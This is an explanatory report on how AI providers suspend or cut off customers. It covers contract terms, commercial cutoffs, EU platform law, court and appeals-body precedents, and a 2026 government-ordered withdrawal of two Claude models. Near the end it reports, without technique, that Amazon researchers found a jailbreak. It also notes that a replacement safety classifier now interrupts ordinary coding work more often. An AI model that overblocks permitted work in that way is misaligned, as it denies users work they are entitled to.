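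Other providers have reserved similar powers. Google's Gemini API terms build on its general terms for developers, and the 2021 version of those general terms let Google end access "for any reason and at any time". AWS's standard customer agreement, which covers Bedrock, has allowed it to suspend access immediately for a breach or a security risk. The agreement has also given customers 30 days to retrieve their data after termination, unless AWS ended the contract for cause.

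### Why a suspension is easier than a termination

Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms protect customers better against termination than against suspension. To terminate a contract for a material breach, Anthropic has to describe the breach and give the customer 30 days to correct it. To suspend a customer, it needs only a reasonable belief that the customer, or any of the customer's users, has broken certain rules. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing, but it can suspend the customer first.

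The terms also set no maximum length for a suspension. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has fixed the cause, "where curable". But a customer who did nothing wrong has nothing to fix, and Anthropic has no deadline for reconsidering. An open-ended suspension can therefore damage a business as much as a termination.

Providers have a good reason to suspend accounts quickly. If a thief has taken over an account, 30 days' notice would give the thief another month to use it. But the provider could still send the reason for the suspension and the date of a review just after the cutoff.

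OpenAI's 2025 agreement set somewhat tighter limits on suspensions. OpenAI had to try to warn the customer first unless the situation was too urgent, keep a security suspension as narrow as it reasonably could, and cooperate in promptly restoring access once it had verified that the customer had fixed the problem. However, the agreement defined a "security emergency" to include any use that could reasonably create liability for OpenAI, which covers much more than an attack.

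Customers can recover very little. Suppose a business pays Anthropic $2,000 a month and loses $100,000 in sales during a two-week suspension. If the terms allowed the suspension, Anthropic owes nothing. If an arbitrator found that Anthropic had no reasonable grounds, the business could argue that the suspension was a breach, but it could recover at most $24,000. It is unlikely to recover even that much, because the terms exclude lost revenue, lost data and the cost of a substitute, which make up most of the losses from a suspension.

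The sums for consumers are smaller. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $120 from Anthropic outside Europe, or $240 from OpenAI. Neither limit would cover the roughly $500 in credit that the security researcher log4j temporarily lost. OpenAI can cancel credits without a refund if a customer tries to sell or transfer them.

Termination can leave a business owing money. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that had committed to a minimum spend had to pay the unspent amount immediately when the agreement ended, unless the customer had ended it because of OpenAI's breach. If OpenAI terminated the agreement three months into a $120,000 annual commitment, the customer could owe $90,000.

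### Users with no contract

Many people who rely on an agent have no contract with the company that runs its model. Suppose a software firm sells a bookkeeping agent to 300 shops and runs it on Claude. Each shop has a contract with the firm, and the firm has a contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend the firm's whole account for a violation by any user. If one shop used the agent for fraud and Anthropic suspended the account, the other 299 shops would lose the agent too.

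Those shops would have to complain to the software firm. The firm's own terms may exclude liability for outages at suppliers. If they don't, the firm has to pay the shops and can't recover much from Anthropic. The shops are unlikely to succeed in a direct claim against the provider. OpenAI's 2025 agreement ruled out any rights for third parties, and contract law generally lets only the parties enforce a contract unless they meant it to benefit someone else.

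Anthropic offers a review to members of a suspended organisation, but this would not help the shops, because they have accounts only with the software firm. They may not even know which provider made the decision.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement offered some protection in a different way. If one end user broke the rules, OpenAI could ask the business, which knew its users better, to suspend that person, and could step in itself if the business did not act promptly. But the agreement did not require OpenAI to ask the business first, and a violation could also justify suspending the whole business.

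### Cutoffs for commercial reasons

Anthropic's business terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build "a competing product or service", to train competing models or to resell access without approval. OpenAI's restriction on competition is narrower. Its 2025 agreement prohibited using a model's answers to develop competing AI models, with exceptions for some sorting and classification models and for customising OpenAI's own models.

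Because Anthropic now sells tools for coding, design, science and security, the clause could cover many software companies that build on Claude. Nothing suggests that Anthropic enforces it against all of them, but customers can't be sure that Anthropic will keep tolerating their products after it launches rivals. Buying through a cloud company may not avoid the restriction, since Anthropic (2024) imposed the same one on customers who used Claude through Google's cloud.

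Another clause lets Anthropic suspend a customer if serving that customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs. The clause appears beside one about services that the law prohibits, so Anthropic may have had new regulation in mind, but the wording doesn't limit it to that case.

Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

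Neither reason involved misuse. Windsurf's contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell which clause Anthropic relied on. Anthropic's current standard terms require 30 days' notice to end a contract without a breach. Windsurf's users had no part in the dispute, and some could keep using Claude in the tool only by supplying their own API keys. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through the following month.

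In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was standard practice. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests, which suggests that it objected to other uses. The public statements don't show what OpenAI's staff had done with Claude Code, so outsiders can't judge whether they broke the terms.

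Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company can therefore lose access even if it has not misused the service.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, which is a security concern, and that the companies could use Claude to help build rival models, which is at least partly a competitive concern. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, though a company might accept the loss to slow down its rivals.

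In 2026 Anthropic restricted agent programs made by others. AI Hackers, an anonymous website, dates the first step to January 9, when Anthropic began blocking outside tools that identified themselves as Claude Code. These tools let people run other companies' agent programs on a Claude subscription. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the tools produced unusual traffic and made users' problems hard to diagnose.

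The following month, The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* described a new restriction on using login tokens from consumer subscriptions in agents such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. Anthropic urged users to switch to API keys. The AI Report called the restriction an update to the consumer terms, but ConductAtlas found that those terms still carried their October 2025 date a year later. The terms already banned most automated access without an API key, so Anthropic was probably clarifying or enforcing an existing rule.

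The restriction also has an obvious financial benefit for the provider. Subscribers pay a flat fee, while API customers pay for each token, and an agent that runs all night can use a great many. OpenClaw users could keep both their agent and the model if they paid the higher price, so the measure is milder than a ban. It still shows how a provider can use control over access to steer customers towards its own agent program.

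### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Providers can also enforce their terms against powerful customers. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. A Microsoft review published in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or broken its terms.

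Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a new review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the investigators had used Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The ministry kept its other services, including cybersecurity.

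Microsoft had no contract with the people whose calls the unit had recorded, but its terms gave it grounds to act on their behalf. This would have been harder under a rule that allowed cutoffs only for threats to the provider or its customers. The case is therefore a good argument for leaving providers some discretion over serious abuse.

The case also shows the limits of that discretion. Microsoft relied on journalists to reveal the use, and seven weeks passed between their report and the cutoff. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and planned to store them with AWS, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

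Microsoft took time to investigate, named the rule at issue and disabled only certain services. The users who found their ChatGPT accounts closed in November were treated very differently, although a ministry suspected of mass surveillance is not the same problem as thousands of accounts suspected of bulk registration. A large customer can get an individual investigation because the provider has more to lose from a mistake.

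### What the law adds

European law gives consumers the clearest protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let only the seller end the contract at its discretion, and those that let the seller end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test and list.

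Anthropic's European terms fit these rules better than its terms for the rest of the world. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the EEA and Switzerland allow the company to cut off a subscriber without notice only for a suspected material breach, a legal requirement or an urgent security reason. Otherwise it must give 30 days' notice and refund the unused part of the subscription. UK consumers get the same protection. Anthropic does not explain why its terms differ by region, but consumer law is the likely reason.

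Some of the European terms could still be challenged. A subscriber who paid for a year and lost the account after a month for a material breach would get no refund for the other eleven months. The directive's list of potentially unfair terms includes those that let a seller end the contract and keep payment for services it has not supplied. A listed term is not automatically unfair, so a court would have to decide whether the breach justified keeping the money.

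European subscribers also have a right to move their data to another provider, but the procedure is designed for customers who leave by choice. It starts with two months' written notice, followed by up to 30 days for the transfer, or longer if there are technical obstacles. Someone who loses their account without warning needs the data much sooner.

These protections cover people acting mainly outside their trade or profession. A freelancer in Berlin who uses a Pro plan for client work could have neither these protections nor those in Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic's European consumer terms prohibit commercial use and exclude liability for lost business, and only the commercial terms include a 30-day period for correcting a breach.

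Consumers elsewhere have weaker protection. Under the standard terms, the New Zealand subscriber whom Anthropic reportedly banned after an identity check would have to sue in San Francisco under Californian law. Those terms also waive claims under other countries' laws, although a court in the consumer's own country might refuse to enforce the waiver.

Every contract under Californian law carries an implied duty of good faith, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992) that this duty does not prohibit what a contract expressly permits. A customer would do better to argue that the provider failed to meet the contract's own standard. Anthropic must "reasonably" believe that a business has broken the rules, so it could have trouble defending a suspension based on an alarm that nobody checked. Its consumer terms outside Europe require only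 that it believe there was a breach.

A provider that acted in bad faith might also lose the protection of its contract's limit on damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the same court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. It added that companies may still limit what they owe for a simple breach of contract. To recover more than the limit, a customer would therefore have to prove a separate wrong, such as fraud, which most mistaken suspensions would not involve.

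There is no well-known court ruling on a wrongful ban from an AI service. The amounts at stake rarely justify a lawsuit, and arbitration is usually private, so even a successful claim may not help the next customer. OpenAI's consumer terms also bar class actions. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, an arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50. New users can opt out of arbitration, but only within 30 days of opening an account, long before most would have reason to think about a ban. An individual can still go to a small claims court, where a case costs less to bring but the outcome seldom binds anyone else.

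## What bans on social media and cloud platforms show about notice and appeal

Courts have rarely ruled on bans from AI services, but they and other outside bodies have reviewed bans by social networks, cloud companies and ride-hailing apps. Those cases raised many of the same problems: contracts that allowed immediate cutoff, a suspension with no end date, accusations without details, and decisions made largely by software. The EU requires some companies to give reasons and hear appeals, and published figures partly show how well this works.

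### Amazon's suspension of Parler

Parler was a social network that ran on AWS's servers and claimed 15 million accounts. On January 9, 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the service at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective way of complying with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". The site went offline on the night of January 10, and Parler sued the next morning.

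Parler argued that its contract with AWS gave it 30 days to correct a breach. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the judge did not accept this argument, because the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and it could suspend any customer in breach. Parler did not deny the breach and acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter, but it produced no evidence of this, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service.

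Parler wanted the court to restore its service while the lawsuit continued, because it faced "extinction" otherwise. The judge accepted that such harm may be irreparable but noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of it. A business cut off by an AI provider might try to argue that money could not make up for its losses, since the provider's standard terms exclude most of the damages it would need.

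This was an early ruling on whether Parler was likely to win, not a final judgment. It also depended heavily on the undisputed breach, so a customer that could show it had broken no rule would have a better case. AWS said it had repeatedly raised its concerns with Parler for weeks, while Parler said it first heard of a breach only hours before the cutoff. A formal written warning with a date and a list of violations would have prevented much of this dispute.

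### Donald Trump's indefinite suspension

Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump went to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its decisions. During the Capitol riot, Trump posted a video and a statement that praised the rioters while telling them to go home. Facebook removed both and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day, it extended the block "indefinitely" and for at least two weeks.

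In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but not its indefinite length. In its decision, *Former President Trump's suspension*, the Board found that his posts broke Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence, and that the risk of further violence justified acting at once. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a set time or disable it permanently, and the Board ruled that Facebook could not keep a user off the platform "with no criteria for when or whether the account will be restored". It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty and refused to choose one itself. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and restored the accounts in early 2023.

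The open-ended suspensions in AI providers' business terms have the same weakness. Providers could fix it by setting an end date or by stating what must happen before a suspension is lifted. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date, as Perez points out, and ended once the required repairs were specified. An AI provider could promise to restore a hijacked account once its owner had replaced the stolen keys. A wrongly suspended customer would need a review date instead.

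The Oversight Board also recommended that Facebook tell users how many violations it had recorded against them and what the penalty for the next one would be. This information would help most people more than the Board could. Trump's case reached the Board because Facebook referred it, and Facebook already gave some prominent accounts an extra internal review to avoid mistakes.

### The German rulings on notice and reply

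In August 2018 Facebook classed two German users' hostile comments about migrants as hate speech and deleted them. It also temporarily stopped the users from posting, commenting or sending messages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled largely in the users' favour on July 29, 2021.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021) sets out the reasoning, based on the court's press release. The judges accepted that clicking "I agree" in a pop-up window had made Facebook's terms part of the contract. They also accepted that Facebook could prohibit speech that was legal. But they held that the terms on deletion and blocking were invalid, because German law does not allow standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party. To be valid, the terms had to commit Facebook to four things:

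- telling users about a deleted post, at least afterwards, and about a planned account block beforehand
- giving the reason
- letting the user respond
- making a new decision after the response

Facebook had to restore the posts because the procedure was missing. The users did not have to show that their comments complied with Facebook's rules.

Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, explains that the court applied ordinary contract law rather than treating Facebook as a government, but considered constitutional rights in deciding what was reasonable. It weighed users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business. A customer of an AI provider might not get the same result, since cutting off an agent that chases unpaid invoices hardly affects anyone's freedom of expression. The customer would probably have to rely on the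 damage to its livelihood instead.

Facebook's lawyer said that holding a hearing before every block was "completely impractical" because the company handled hundreds of cases a day. Anthropic's recent bans average about 63,000 a day. But software can send notices and collect replies at almost any scale. The main expense is having someone reconsider the cases in which a user responds.

### Drivers deactivated by Uber

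In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered when a decision counts as human rather than automated. Four Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

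Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software flagged suspected fraud, and two members of a risk team then had to examine other facts before confirming it. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had not explained what these employees contributed, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers. Those three won, but the fourth lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

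*Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), by Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases on the drivers' behalf, quotes the court as finding that the staff's involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications the staff had, and they worked in Kraków, far from the drivers they were judging. The case was about how Uber had reached its decisions, not whether any driver had committed fraud.

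Uber had also refused to explain the decisions, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. AI providers have the same concern. The court held that this risk could not justify Uber withholding everything from the three drivers. A company could presumably still keep some details of its detection methods secret.

The same day, the court also ruled in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company, which concerned access to data and not deactivation. Drivers wanted to see, among other things, the "fraud probability score" that Ola had given them. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court required the information to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. The court ordered Ola to provide the data.

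The Uber drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning their case. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, notes that the violations included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud. A company therefore can't avoid the rule simply by calling a cutoff a suspension. Uber is appealing. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber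 says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

Article 22 may become weaker. The European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the new text would let a company make a decision by automated means alone even when a person could have made it.

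### How long outside review took

| Cutoff | Reviewer | Time from cutoff to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Parler | US federal court | 10 days | Service not restored |
| Facebook and Trump | Oversight Board | About four months | Suspension upheld, indefinite length rejected |
| Facebook and two German users | Federal Court of Justice | Almost three years | Posts restored |
| Uber and four drivers | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | At least two years and eight months for one driver | Three of the four won |

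A business that uses an agent to pay its suppliers could not wait for most of these rulings. Parler got a quick ruling because it asked for an emergency order, but it had to show within days, without access to AWS's internal documents, that it was likely to win. It came back online about a month later by moving to another host. For most customers, the provider's own review will therefore matter more than a later court ruling.

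### The EU's rules, step by step

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a sequence of protections. Its widest duty applies to *hosting services*, which store information for their users. Further duties apply to *online platforms*, which also make that information public at the user's request. Facebook is an online platform, while a company that only rents out storage is a hosting service. Most small companies are exempt from the further duties.

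If Instagram suspends a baker's account over a photo, Article 17 requires it to send the baker a statement of reasons by the time the suspension starts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, lists the required contents: the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the rule the baker broke and why the photo breaks it, and the ways to appeal. Companies do not have to send a statement for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, which covers most spam, or when they act on certain government orders to remove illegal content.

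Article 20 gives the baker at least six months to complain to Instagram free of charge. The Act lets a company automate the original suspension, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the company may not leave those decisions to software alone.

If the baker loses, they can appeal under Article 21 to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases. The appeal costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision.

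Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable time. The platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person posted, their seriousness and, if possible, the person's intent. The article does not cover suspensions for breaking a company's own rules, which are much more common.

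Two other laws protect people who earn a living through platforms. A 2019 regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give reasons when they suspended a business that sold to consumers through them. They also had to give 30 days' notice before ending service to a business altogether, with exceptions for legal obligations and repeated violations. The Commission proposed repealing that regulation in the same November 2025 package.

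The Platform Work Directive of 2024 has the strictest rules. It covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The company must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer any request for a review within two weeks. The Digital Services Act lets software suspend an account and requires human review only on appeal. Only this approach would be practical for a provider trying to stop an agent in seconds.

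### What the reversal figures show

In the second half of 2025, eight large social networks submitted 630 million statements of reasons to the EU's public database, or about 3.4 million a day (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

Many of these statements explain little. The Act requires them to be as precise "as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that this has no official benchmark. The paper cites research in which over 99.8 percent of statements relied on the company's own terms instead of the law. Earlier studies found that companies mostly did not identify the exact provision. The database also handles some actions against accounts poorly because it is designed around individual pieces of content. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency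 or completeness at all eight companies, and some gave contradictory information in different reports. A legal duty to give reasons can produce hundreds of millions of notices without telling many users what they did wrong.

Appeals have had more visible results. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years. They would have reversed some of these anyway, since the large platforms already had appeals before the Act. The reversal rate of about 30 percent mentioned earlier covers only the decisions that users challenged.

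The best evidence from outside the companies comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) covers November 2024 to August 2025. The centre received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which more than 3,300 were within its remit. It made over 1,500 decisions, and more than three-quarters of them went against the platform.

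That figure makes the platforms look worse at judging cases than they were. When a platform does not supply the disputed content, the centre issues a *default decision* in the user's favour without judging the case. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that default decisions made up about two-thirds of the platforms' losses. Out of 1,500 decisions, that would be roughly 750 defaults, 375 losses after a review of the content and 375 wins for the platforms. So when the centre examined the content, it disagreed with the platform about half the time. That is still a high rate, but people with strong cases are more likely to pursue them this far.

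Suspended users in the EU can appeal to an independent body, but suspensions are especially hard to review because platforms often don't provide the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the content the centre needed for an independent review. YouTube provided no content during the first reporting period, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it, as Dawn reported.

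### Meta's wrongful bans in 2026

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would use AI more to judge accounts and handle appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. That month, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision" (New York Times, cited in Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*).

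More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened. Google and OpenAI also reversed AI bans after publicity, when ordinary appeals had failed.

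Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault of Toronto in September 2026. According to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post based on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she expected to include human help, but she reached another chatbot, which closed her request. Nobody outside Meta knows why it banned her, so her case is evidence of a poor appeal process but not necessarily of a wrongful ban.

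Meta responds that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. If so, automating the first decision may protect users better than the staff did. But we can't tell from the 13 percent figure how often the tools or the staff make mistakes, and Constantin gives no figure for how often automated appeals correct them.

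Meta's error rate also depends on whether it divides its mistakes by its enforcement actions or by all content. In January 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, estimated that one or two in every ten enforcement actions the month before may have been mistakes. Meta has since reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content in a quarter. If users post 10,000 items and Meta removes 50, five of them wrongly, then 10 percent of its removals are mistakes but only 0.05 percent of all posts are affected. An AI provider could make its bans look more accurate in the same way, by dividing its mistaken bans by all its users instead of by the users it banned.

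EU law should have given Hanson more protection than Ault had. If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal, Meta broke Article 20, though nobody has publicly established how Meta decided the appeal. She could also have gone to an outside body, whatever Meta told her about further reviews.

### How far the rules reach AI services

Most of these rules do not clearly apply to a customer who loses an agent. Anthropic states that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall under the Digital Services Act. Its February 2026 report under the Act covers only those aspects, and not the programming interface through which businesses run their own agents. The report's overview mentions blocking illegal web addresses in search results and taking action against accounts, but does not give the number of accounts suspended.

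This gap exists largely because of how an online platform is defined. Conversations with a model are normally private, and so is an agent's work on a company's database. A feature that lets users publish what they have made with Claude fits the definition better. A user might therefore have a right to appeal the removal of a shared page but not the loss of the agent that built it.

Article 17 could reach further because it covers all hosting services. A provider that stores an agent's files and history at the customer's request arguably hosts them, and would then have to give reasons if it closed the account over that content. The argument is weaker for a model that only answers requests and stores little. It is also weak for a ban over a shared payment card or an unsupported location, because Article 17 concerns restrictions based on the information a user provides.

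The laws for marketplace sellers and platform workers fit less well. A developer who sells agents to consumers through a provider's app store might count as a marketplace seller, but a firm that only buys access to a model would not. The Platform Work Directive protects people who do work organised by an app, not the app's customers.

The GDPR is the most promising route for an individual, because it applies to AI companies as it does to Uber. A freelance programmer in Berlin who lost her account through an entirely automated decision could argue that it cut off her income. The provider could answer that she could buy another company's model the same day, whereas a driver banned from Uber loses all of Uber's passengers. Her argument would be stronger if she also lost months of saved work. A company could not bring this claim, because Article 22 covers only individuals.

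### Where agents differ from posts

Losing a social media account mainly silences its owner, though it can also destroy a business like the Hansons'. A company that loses an agent may be unable to pay suppliers or answer customers, and the harm can begin within minutes. This is a reason to give agent users faster appeals than social media users get. Parler's position was closer to that of agent users, because AWS took Parler's whole service offline.

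The danger from leaving an agent running can also grow faster. When Facebook deletes a post, it can usually leave the account open while the user responds. With an agent, even a ten-minute warning can help a data thief, as in the migration example, so the advance notice the German court required could defeat the purpose of a cutoff. A provider could still do most of what the court required by stopping the agent first, then immediately giving the reason and inviting a reply. A dispute over resale or a competing product involves no urgency that would justify skipping the warning.

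Evidence about an agent's actions is also harder to share. Trump's posts were public, so anyone could compare them with Facebook's rules. Determining whether an agent was attacking a network or testing it may require a contract the provider has never seen and logs divided between the provider and the customer. Those logs can contain passwords or the private data of people outside the dispute. An outside reviewer would need secure access to the logs and enough technical knowledge to interpret them.

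The default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe would also be riskier for agents. When a social network fails to hand over a disputed post, the Centre decides for the user. This puts pressure on the company at little risk, particularly as the ruling isn't binding. A similar but binding rule for AI providers could return an agent that had been hacking to its operator because the provider missed a deadline for sending logs.

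## Cutoffs ordered by governments

A provider can't safely reverse a cutoff that a government has ordered, as it could a mistaken ban of its own. The customer may have broken no rules, and appealing to the provider may not help. In June 2026 the US government imposed the broadest such cutoff of an AI service so far, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models three days after releasing them.

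### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the diversion filters described earlier.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he also tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and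 the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by the next morning.

| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| June 12, early | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
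| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from both models |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access |
| June 26 | The department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifted the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

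The first organisations to regain access were on a list attached to Lutnick's letter of June 26. The letter also cleared their foreign employees, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick noted in the letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

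Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique reported by Amazon in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests, so the restored model interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often than it did before the cutoff.

### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company might not know which of its tools and agents called the withdrawn models, because some software adopts the newest model automatically. It added that a replacement might also need new checks under the company's own policies, its promises to customers or industry rules.

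The most detailed public account of harm to a business came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and whose development team includes Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the US government and called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that a company in such a fast-moving field can't catch up after a suspension. Legion was seeking a court order, so it had a reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms, and its developers could presumably have used a weaker Claude model.

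Better identity checks would have helped Anthropic's American customers but not Legion, because the order deliberately barred Legion's Canadian developers on the basis of nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data. With that information, Anthropic could obey a similar order without cutting off everyone. But a government might find such an order easier to issue, because it would disrupt fewer Americans.

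The cutoff also affected people working on security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both models when it lost access to them. The Glasswing partners lost the version of the model that Anthropic had given them to find flaws in important software.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on X, which is summarised in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability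 of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

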